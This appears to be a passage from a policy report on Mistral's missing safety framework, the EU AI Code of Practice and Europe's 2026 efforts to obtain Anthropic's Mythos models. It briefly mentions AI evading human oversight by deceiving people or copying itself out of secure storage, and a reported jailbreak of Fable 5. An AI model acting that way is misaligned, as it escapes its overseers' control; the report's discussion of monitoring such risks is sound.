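Mistral's size does not excuse its failure to publish a framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells mainly to businesses, published one, as did Magic, a small American start-up that signed the commitments later.

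Mistral signed the commitments as a frontier developer, which weakens the better defence that they cover only frontier models and that its own models trailed the leaders. Cohere could have made the same excuse. Accepting this defence would also leave France with no restraint by Mistral to offer other governments. Mistral might instead have prepared a framework for the AI Office under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, but in Seoul it had promised to publish one.

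Mistral's other disclosures did not fill the gap. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, examined Mistral Medium 3, released three months after the Paris deadline. Mistral scored zero on disclosure of the risks it had considered, the results of pre-release risk tests, any outside pre-release evaluation, and risk thresholds. The threshold score is the most telling, because a developer could earn that point just by stating that it used no thresholds. Mistral got a point for describing how it protects model weights from theft, which clause III also requires. The report measures only what a company discloses, so Mistral may have run tests that it did not disclose.

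In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last for safety and contrasted this with the EU's lead in regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and is not a neutral judge, though outside experts did the grading. The institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives two of the nine companies an F for safety frameworks, and Mistral was probably one of them. An F could mean a very poor framework or none, so the grade does not show whether Mistral published one in 2026. Any framework it did publish that year was at least ten months late.

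Publishing a framework didn't prove much either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 that existed and found many of their commitments too vague to predict what the company would do. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%. Clause IV has also lost force among the companies that did publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Still, outsiders could see these changes because the companies had put their commitments in writing.

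Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had never shown much interest in the dangers behind the commitments. A month before Seoul, he told the New York Times that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most mental work, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. In October 2026 he dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Someone who holds that view can still test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is most of what the commitments require.

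### Paris, February 2025

In Seoul, ministers had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and wanted proposals to discuss before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would cover AI's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons and to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. Shared thresholds would have fixed the worst flaw in the companies' commitments, which is that each company sets its own.

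The Paris summit did not produce them. Its closing statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and merely noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Most of the statement dealt with wider access to AI, AI's effects on work, its energy use and AI in the public interest.

The change of direction began well before the summit. In late 2023 CSIS expected a second "AI Safety Summit" in France, but by May 2024 it was called the "AI Action Summit". That was six months before Donald Trump won the American election, so France cannot have chosen the name to suit his government. The Seoul summit had already put innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

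In Paris, investment got most of the attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. Mensch announced that Mistral would build a data centre near Paris. On the eve of the summit, when Mistral's safety framework was due, Macron urged television viewers to download the company's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT.

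The French government disputed that it had abandoned safety. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, said the organisers did not want to spend all their time on risks when the opportunities were real too. France wanted to involve countries that had had little say at Bletchley, and it made trust in AI one of the summit's five themes. Ten days before the summit, it also linked existing public bodies to form INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The organisers could fairly point out that around 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, far more than had signed at Bletchley. But the statement asked much less of developers than Bletchley's had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

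### Two refusals

The United States and the UK did not sign the summit's statement. J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. It denied following the American lead.

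Taken at face value, the British and American objections conflict. A firmer text on severe risk might have won over the British, but Vance would have found it even harder to accept. Neither government mentioned Mistral in its explanation. Mistral also gave France no visible way to change the American position, even though the most capable models were American and any agreement on severe risk would have to cover their developers.

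France might have had more success with the UK, since both governments had backed the work on thresholds in Seoul. As host, France could have asked every signatory to present its framework and explain its thresholds. But it would have had to start with Mistral, its own national champion, which had nothing to present. That made the request awkward for France to raise, and it is the clearest way Mistral made France a weaker convenor on risk. The public record shows no sign that French officials dropped the idea to protect the company, and they may never have considered it.

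France also had reasons unrelated to Mistral to prefer investment. It wanted foreign money for data centres and had plenty of nuclear electricity to power them. Macron promised in Paris to simplify Europe's rules and realign them with the rest of the world's, which pleased many companies besides Mistral.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, called its own the AI Impact Summit. The voluntary closing declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI through access to computing, skills and scientific cooperation. More than 80 countries backed it, including the United States, even though its delegation had used the summit to reject global governance of AI. The developers' commitments in New Delhi concerned data on how people use AI and better testing in different languages. Neither covered the thresholds or the decision not to deploy, so signing them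 could not make up for a missing Seoul framework.

Macron told the summit that Europe was a place for innovation and investment as well as rules, and he pressed for the protection of children online. Mensch also attended and told CNBC that AI could replace more than half of the software that companies currently buy. European governments got a declaration that the Americans would sign, but it left out nearly everything that had made Bletchley unusual.

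India hosted a summit without having a developer as advanced as Mistral, so France's turn as host is weak evidence that Mistral had raised France's standing. India also put development ahead of severe risk with no such company to protect, which suggests that France might have done the same without Mistral. A strong local AI industry does not force a host to play down risk either, since the UK put catastrophic harm at the centre of its summit even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. South Korea's Naver signed the commitments in Seoul and then published its framework. France had the same opportunity with Mistral in the nine months before its own summit.

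## 2025 to August 2026: the Code of Practice and the request for a pause

Mistral could ignore its Seoul promise without penalty. From 2 August 2025, the AI Act made much of the same work a legal duty for any company whose model posed systemic risk. The Act describes this duty in a few lines, which require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but do not specify which tests to run or how bad a result must be before a developer has to hold a model back. The EU left those details to a Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that refuse have to convince the AI Office in some other way.

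### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code of Practice. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. Almost 1,000 people attended the online opening session that September. They then split into four working groups and could comment on each draft in a meeting. The European Commission said they could also send written comments within two weeks.

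The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission had expected a final version in April, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May. The Commission received the finished text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

The European Commission gave developers better access than anyone else, inviting them to separate workshops with the experts at every stage. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, names Mistral among the companies involved. Fifteen of the companies reportedly invited, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and insiders told the investigators that these organisations never received the minutes. In their own meetings, they had to submit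 questions through a polling tool and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. They got one workshop, after the third draft.

The case for the separate workshops was reasonable, because developers know best whether a test is practical. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. But *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical commentary from Tech Policy Press, describes unequal access even among developers, with bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text for a small group of leading American companies. If that is right, Mistral had better access than a university but worse access than its largest competitors. It could still turn to the French government, which had a say through the AI Board, the body of member states that had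 to approve the Code.

### What changed between drafts

The main changes that critics objected to came in the third draft. The experts later reversed some of them.

| Subject | First two drafts | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk that developers may choose to consider | Not among the four risks that every covered developer must assess, but developers must consider it when looking for others |
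| Disinformation and elections | Large-scale disinformation in the first draft, large-scale manipulation in the second | Risks to democratic processes become optional | "Harmful manipulation" is one of the four compulsory risks |
| Datasets obtained from others | Developers check them for copyright problems | Developers make reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No separate measure |
| Copyright infringement by users | Prohibited | Developers make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output | Developers add technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms |

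Google and Microsoft had asked in identical wording for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. After the third draft, MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. Brando Benifei, one of those MEPs, told Fortune that he had met the AI Office's experts and expected improvements. The final text included some of what he wanted.

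There is no good public evidence that Mistral changed any particular provision of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes lobbying papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft, but none from Mistral. The final text contains easier terms for smaller companies, which suited Mistral, but the AI Act had already called for them.

The disputes mostly concerned discrimination, elections and copyright. The final Code still requires developers to assess the dangers that dominate AI risk diplomacy, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a model.

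### From risk assessment to incident report

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that starts during development and continues while the model is on the market.

A developer with a new model that is good at finding software flaws must have a Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the developer manages risk across its models. For cyberattacks, it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also explain whether governments have any influence over its decision to release a model.

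The developer then writes scenarios of how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because tests may not reveal everything the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market.

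By the time of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs for each test. It also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately.

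After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its strongest version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. If its model contributes to a serious incident, it has to report to the AI Office within:

- two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage;
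- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

As in Seoul, developers choose their own limits, but they now have to justify them to a regulator, which sees the test results and can object.

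### Where the Code is easier on Mistral

Parts of this process work poorly for open weights. Developers cannot withdraw a model people have already downloaded, or see how they use it, so developers may learn of an incident only from the press or the police. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to monitor such sources, and suggest withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

The Code also exempts a model from the security measures if a more capable model has published weights. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. In practice, a near-frontier developer may not have to protect its unreleased weights if a Chinese company has published a better model.

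Developers get further relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable earlier one. They need not give outside evaluators the same access, update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. But the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know the earlier model very well. For most companies, that means comparing the new model with one of their own. Mistral would find it hard to use this relief for a new flagship, because it presumably wants each flagship to outperform the last.

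Small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, can put less detail in their Model Reports. Mistral may have qualified when it signed, but it has since grown past 750 staff, the EU's limit for the larger category.

### What the AI Office learns from the Code

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to share much of the private information that might make a domestic developer useful to officials, such as failed safeguards, full test results and plans for the next model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the full Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety chapter. If these companies keep their commitments, the AI Office will learn about frontier models directly from their developers. Europe got this access by regulating a large market and would have it even if Mistral did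 not exist.

This access has gaps. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list, although the AI Act applies to all of them if they offer their models in the EU. Companies also write their own Model Reports, so a regulator needs experienced people to notice which test is missing. Staff who had trained models at Mistral could be very useful for this. The AI Office must also protect companies' confidential information, which limits what European officials can share with other governments.

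### July 2025: a pause and a signature

On 2 July 2025, EU officials presented a final draft of the Code to developers. A day later, more than 45 business leaders published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the AI Act. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported that they wanted to pause both the duties for general-purpose models, due that August, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The signatories blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" for endangering European competitiveness. Mensch signed, as did the heads of Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy. They belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, which the American investment firm General Catalyst had organised.

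The Commission publicly rejected a pause on 4 July and published the Code on 10 July. On 11 July OpenAI announced that it would sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described OpenAI as the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral. Mistral therefore went from asking for a two-year delay to accepting the Code within eight days. Kroet (2025) lists Mistral among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August.

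Signing the code did not contradict asking for a pause, because a company can want a law delayed and still prepare to obey it. By 11 July the duties were certain to start on time, and Mistral could choose only how to show that it complied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so signing was a sensible precaution. That doesn't explain why Mistral signed first, since the Commission had given developers until the end of July. Perhaps it wanted the Commission's goodwill, because it was also hoping for public contracts and for rules that favoured European suppliers.

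The timing makes it less likely that Mistral used the letter to bargain for a softer Code. When the letter appeared, developers had already seen a final draft and about a week remained for changes. Earlier in the process, the threat of refusing to sign did give companies leverage. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke", and that officials would concede enough to get them. Meta and Google made that threat publicly. Mistral may have done so privately, but there is no record of it.

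Mistral's wish for lighter rules is easier to establish. It campaigned against binding rules for models in 2023, asked for a pause in 2025 and wanted further changes in 2026. Its reasons were less consistent. In 2023 Mensch argued that the law should regulate applications of AI instead of models, but the 2025 letter also asked to delay the rules on high-risk applications. That may partly reflect the interests of his co-signatories, since carmakers and airlines use AI in their products and operations. But Mistral was one of the few named companies that the pause for general-purpose models would have helped directly.

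The signatories had a fair complaint about timing. The experts finished the Code more than two months after the legal deadline, and a company can hardly build a testing programme in 23 days. But this only justifies a delay of several months, and the Act already provided a year without enforcement for new models and two years to bring older ones into line.

A two-year pause would also have helped every American developer, because none would have had to submit a Model Report or an incident report to the AI Office before August 2027. When the American government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, European officials would have had no legal claim to information about what those models could do. Mensch was asking Europe to give up one of its few independent sources of information about frontier models for two years.

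### The playbook of April 2026

Mistral published 22 proposals for European AI policy on 7 April 2026, the date of KultureGeek's report on them. They mostly concern visas, investment, public contracts and data. The sixth asks the EU to simplify its digital laws "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals". On AI regulation specifically, Mistral AI wants the EU to:

- make the availability of standards and guidelines "a prerequisite for the application of new rules";
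- clarify documentation requirements and "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose AI;
- let developers of general-purpose models use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision;
- exempt companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one under another law.

Making new rules wait for standards is a more flexible version of the pause. It is reasonable to want to know how to comply before a duty begins. But industry experts do much of the work on technical standards, so companies could postpone a law by working slowly. A fixed final date would prevent that, and Mistral does not propose one. The Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with final dates by which the rules would apply regardless.

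Mistral's request on thresholds is hard to interpret because the AI Act already contains a compute threshold, and Mistral does not say whether it wants a higher number, a different measure or just clearer guidance. A threshold based on tested capabilities might better separate dangerous models from merely expensive ones, whereas a higher compute threshold would mainly exempt developers of Mistral's size.

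Mistral also wants a single EU platform for reporting incidents under the laws on cybersecurity and personal data, with common deadlines, such as 72 hours. It does not list the AI Act among those laws, so the Code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure incidents would presumably remain. A single platform could help companies that now have to report the same attack to several regulators.

Some of the proposals would increase regulation. Mistral proposes that AI companies with annual revenue above €500 million submit independently checked environmental assessments before they can win public contracts, and that this information be added to the documentation the AI Act requires. The assessments would use the actual electricity supply where a company trains and runs its models. That would favour data centres in France, where most electricity is nuclear.

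On copyright, Mistral proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that offers AI models commercially in Europe. The levy would support European culture, and the companies would be "shielded from liability" for training on material available on the web. The Code that Mistral had signed nine months earlier requires developers to respect website owners who opt out of such training. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* summarises a Financial Times article in which Mensch argued that this opt-out system was unworkable.

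None of the 22 proposals deals with testing for dangerous capabilities, sharing warnings between governments or negotiating limits on AI. Mensch complains in his foreword that Europe has lost influence abroad, but his remedies are almost entirely industrial. That is unsurprising in a company's list of policy requests, but the playbook offers European diplomats very little to use in talks on severe risk.

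### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU changed the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Start under the 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | August 2027 |
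| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Not specified in Sifted's account |

The Omnibus delayed other duties, but not those for general-purpose models. These had already applied for almost a year, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule six days later. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

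The business leaders got 16 of the 24 months of delay they had wanted for high-risk uses and no delay for general-purpose models. This is almost the reverse of what Mistral wanted in 2023, because the EU postponed the rules on applications and kept those on models. Mistral gained indirectly because its customers have more time before they must comply, but its own duties did not change. Dozens of other companies wanted the delay too, so the Omnibus is poor evidence of Mistral's influence.

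### Enforcement from 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order a recall. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to Mistral Medium 3. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

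There is still no public sign of a safety framework or a Model Report under the Code from Mistral. The European Commission's page lists Mistral as a signatory of the whole Code but does not show which signatories have submitted documents. Neither Mistral nor the Commission has announced an information request, but the Commission does not have to announce one, so this is only weak evidence that none has been made.

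Mistral may also have complied by giving the AI Office a complete framework without publishing anything. The Code of Practice requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Alternatively, Mistral may not yet have been required to give the AI Office a framework. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses about 41 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so it would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations only after about 10^25 / (6 × 41 × 10^9), or 41 trillion tokens. That is about as much text as the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. Large 3 could easily have stayed below the threshold, in which case the safety duties would not apply unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. Signing the safety chapter doesn't show that Mistral had a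 systemic-risk model, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers without such models may also sign it. Given the size of its 2026 cluster, Mistral could not count on this exemption for long.

### Urging the same rules on others

Mistral's request for a pause came at a bad time for European diplomacy. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Americans also pressed for a pause in applying the Act. Less than three months later, the head of Europe's leading AI company asked for much the same thing, so an American negotiator could now point out that European industry agreed with Washington.

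Mistral's signature also helped the Commission. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August, the American government accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission could answer that charge more easily because a French company had already committed to the same terms. If Mistral had refused, OpenAI and Google would have had an excellent excuse to refuse too, though nobody has shown that Mistral's decision affected theirs.

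The Commission's conduct probably mattered more. It refused the pause for general-purpose models although Mistral and the American government both wanted one, and it kept to that position in the Omnibus. Other governments have reason to take a regulator more seriously when it turns down its own national champion. The letter would have damaged Europe's standing much more if the Commission had granted the pause.

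The EU still has the problem that France had as host in Paris. An EU official who wants Japan or India to require safety frameworks cannot show them a published framework from Mistral. If the other government asks whether Mistral has met the same standard, the official may know the answer but be unable to share it, because the documents are confidential. Mistral could solve this by publishing a summary of its framework, which the Code allows even when it does not require it. The AI Office could help by listing which signatories have filed a framework.

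## May to September 2026: access to US models and seats in the risk talks

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. European officials were eager to examine it, but the Commission could not use the AI Act to demand access to a model for another four months. According to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*, the model found thousands of critical flaws in the leading operating systems and web browsers, including some that people had missed for 27 years. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but also help attackers break in.

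Anthropic therefore kept Mythos off general sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group of mostly American companies that look for and fix flaws in their own systems. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* lists Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and the security firm CrowdStrike among the early users. The only known user outside the United States was the British government, whose AI Security Institute had tested the model before launch.

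### OpenAI offers, Anthropic hesitates

On 11 May Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that OpenAI was offering access to its new model on its own initiative. He said the Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, but it was too early to guess whether those talks would lead to access. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had declined a meeting with MEPs and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the week before, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier added that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

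The EU secured access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that month, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. One way Mistral might give Europe bargaining weight is as an alternative supplier, but the Commission's alternative in this case was American. Regnier publicly contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, and his quoted remarks do not mention Mistral.

The other obstacle was the US government, and competition between two American companies could not help with that. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed official permission to share the model with foreign governments. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the US government had already blocked some of Anthropic's attempts to admit more users on national security grounds. Senior Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask for access in person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead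 of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told them the following weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model.

### What Mensch told the inquiry

Mensch appeared before the National Assembly's inquiry into France's digital dependencies on 12 May, the day after Regnier's briefing. The Assemblée nationale's official record, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), lists Mistral's director of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, as the other witness. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, Mensch said that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, a claim that bore directly on the EU's negotiations.

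If Mensch was right, the Commission was spending months asking an American company for something it could get in Paris. His claim is plausible if he meant recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out, which many models can do. It is much harder to search millions of lines, separate real flaws from false alarms and write a program that exploits the real ones. To support a claim about that task, he would need a test comparing the models on the same unexamined software, and none of the published accounts of the hearing mentions one.

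Anthropic later gave the weaker version of the claim some support, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the flaws shown in a demonstration that had alarmed American officials. But those flaws were few, minor and already known, so the comparison reveals little about whether the other models could find the decades-old ones that Mythos had discovered.

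By early June some French organisations were using Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, through Glasswing, instead of treating Mistral's models as a substitute. They may have wanted a second opinion on their systems, which is sensible in security work, but their use of Mythos suggests that they expected it to find problems that the models they could already use would miss.

Mensch argued that letting Mythos scan the French army's code would create a dependence that was nearly impossible to reverse. The army would have to send its code to a model running on somebody else's servers, whereas it can run an open-weight Mistral model on its own servers. His warning applies better to continuous scanning than to a single audit, because repaired flaws stay repaired if the supplier later withdraws the model, but new software needs new scans. Refusing the audit is also risky if Mensch is wrong that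 Mistral's models are equal to Mythos, because an enemy with a model like Mythos could find flaws that Mistral's models miss.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in early June together with Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reportedly found in Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

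About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were using Mythos 5 through Glasswing when Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The organisations worked in energy, water, health and telecommunications, and some were in France, Germany and Italy.

Accounts differ on whether ENISA was among the users who lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among them. But MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The Commission took part in the negotiations, so its account is more reliable. ENISA therefore lost an offer of access that it had not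 yet been able to use.

| User | Before the order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | Fable 5 | From 1 July, with lower usage limits for the first week |
| Selected American companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Glasswing members in other countries | Mythos 5 | After the US government lifted the order on 30 June |
| ENISA | An offer of Mythos | Had access by 10 September |

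The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. Britain had a good claim to one, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards alongside the US government in the weeks before launch. British officials therefore already knew a good deal about the model. Since a close ally with that knowledge could not get an exemption, Europe had little reason to expect one on the strength of Mistral's inside knowledge.

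### Évian: who came and what they asked for

President Macron hosted the G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto notes that founders and chief executives of AI companies had never before attended a working session with G7 leaders. Mahli (2026) describes the company heads as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with the leaders.

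The guest list suggests that Mensch had a seat because he ran a French AI company. The National (2026) reported that every G7 country would have a company there. According to WTOP News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), Canada had Cohere, which had bought Germany's Aleph Alpha earlier in the year; Germany had Black Forest Labs; Italy had Domyn; Japan had Sakana AI; and the UK had Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. India, a guest at the summit, had Sarvam AI. France would probably have invited another company if Mistral had not existed. According to Clubic, Mensch told the summit that the main question for countries other than the United States was control of their AI supply chain. His point gave the leaders no new information about the danger that had prompted the American order.

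Macron made a commercial case for access, saying that the US government should want Mythos to be widely available because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could switch it off (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to have the best models, because Europe and America used each other's technology and their financial systems were interconnected. When a reporter asked whether the other G7 countries had requested access, Macron said he had raised the matter forcefully, according to Newsday.

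Macron's argument works only if customers who avoid American AI can buy something else. Providing that alternative is the most plausible way Mistral helped Europe at Évian. But Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, gave the same warning about a sudden cut-off, and India had no developer as advanced as Mistral. The Chinese open-weight models also gave every government there another option, at least for ordinary work.

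The delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which the US government would let chosen countries or companies use the most advanced American models to defend against cyberattacks. Unnamed sources told The National that the partners would "exchange innovations" to stop China from catching up with American and European technology. That phrase is the closest thing to an offer to trade European technology for access. The sources did not say which innovations they meant, and ASML's chipmaking machines would fit at least as well as Mistral's models.

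The summit ended without an agreement on access. The leaders instead asked officials and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced models would affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, though far less than the world needed. Clubic pointed out that the US government would decide who counted as a trusted partner and could change its mind at any time.

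### Why access returned

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, lifted the order on 30 June in return for promises from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. None of these promises involves a European government, and the article's account of the terms does not mention European rivals.

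European pressure may still have helped. Amodei met President Trump at Évian, where Macron had brought them together with the other leaders, and Trump later said that he no longer considered Anthropic a threat to national security. The Commission was also talking to the White House. However, the US government had strong reasons of its own to back down, because American customers had also lost Fable and more than 120 specialists had signed an open letter against the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

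The first users to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were all American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If the US government had been responding mainly to its allies, it would probably have included some of them in that group.

Several news outlets suggested that officials worried foreign competitors would gain ground while a leading American model was out of use. The Next Web treats this as analysis because the government did not give it as a reason. Officials may well have had this worry, but it would have been mainly about Chinese companies. There is no evidence that anyone eased the order because Europe had Mistral.

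News of ENISA's access came on 10 September, 101 days after the 1 June reports of Anthropic's offer. The order was in force for only 18 of those days, and 72 of them came after the US government lifted it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has explained the delay, but the unsettled question of what Anthropic could see inside European systems may explain some of it.

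The Commission's powers under the AI Act had been in force for just over five weeks when access came. Regnier had threatened in May to use them, which gave Anthropic a reason to settle, though nobody has shown that the threat worked. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was by then also testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) likewise describes a negotiation between Brussels and the developer.

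Other countries' access to US models makes it even harder to credit Mistral with Europe's. Australian organisations were using Mythos 5 in early June, although Australia has no developer comparable to Mistral. The British government had tested the preview before anyone in the EU could use it. Europe's market, law and network of critical infrastructure are enough to explain what it obtained.

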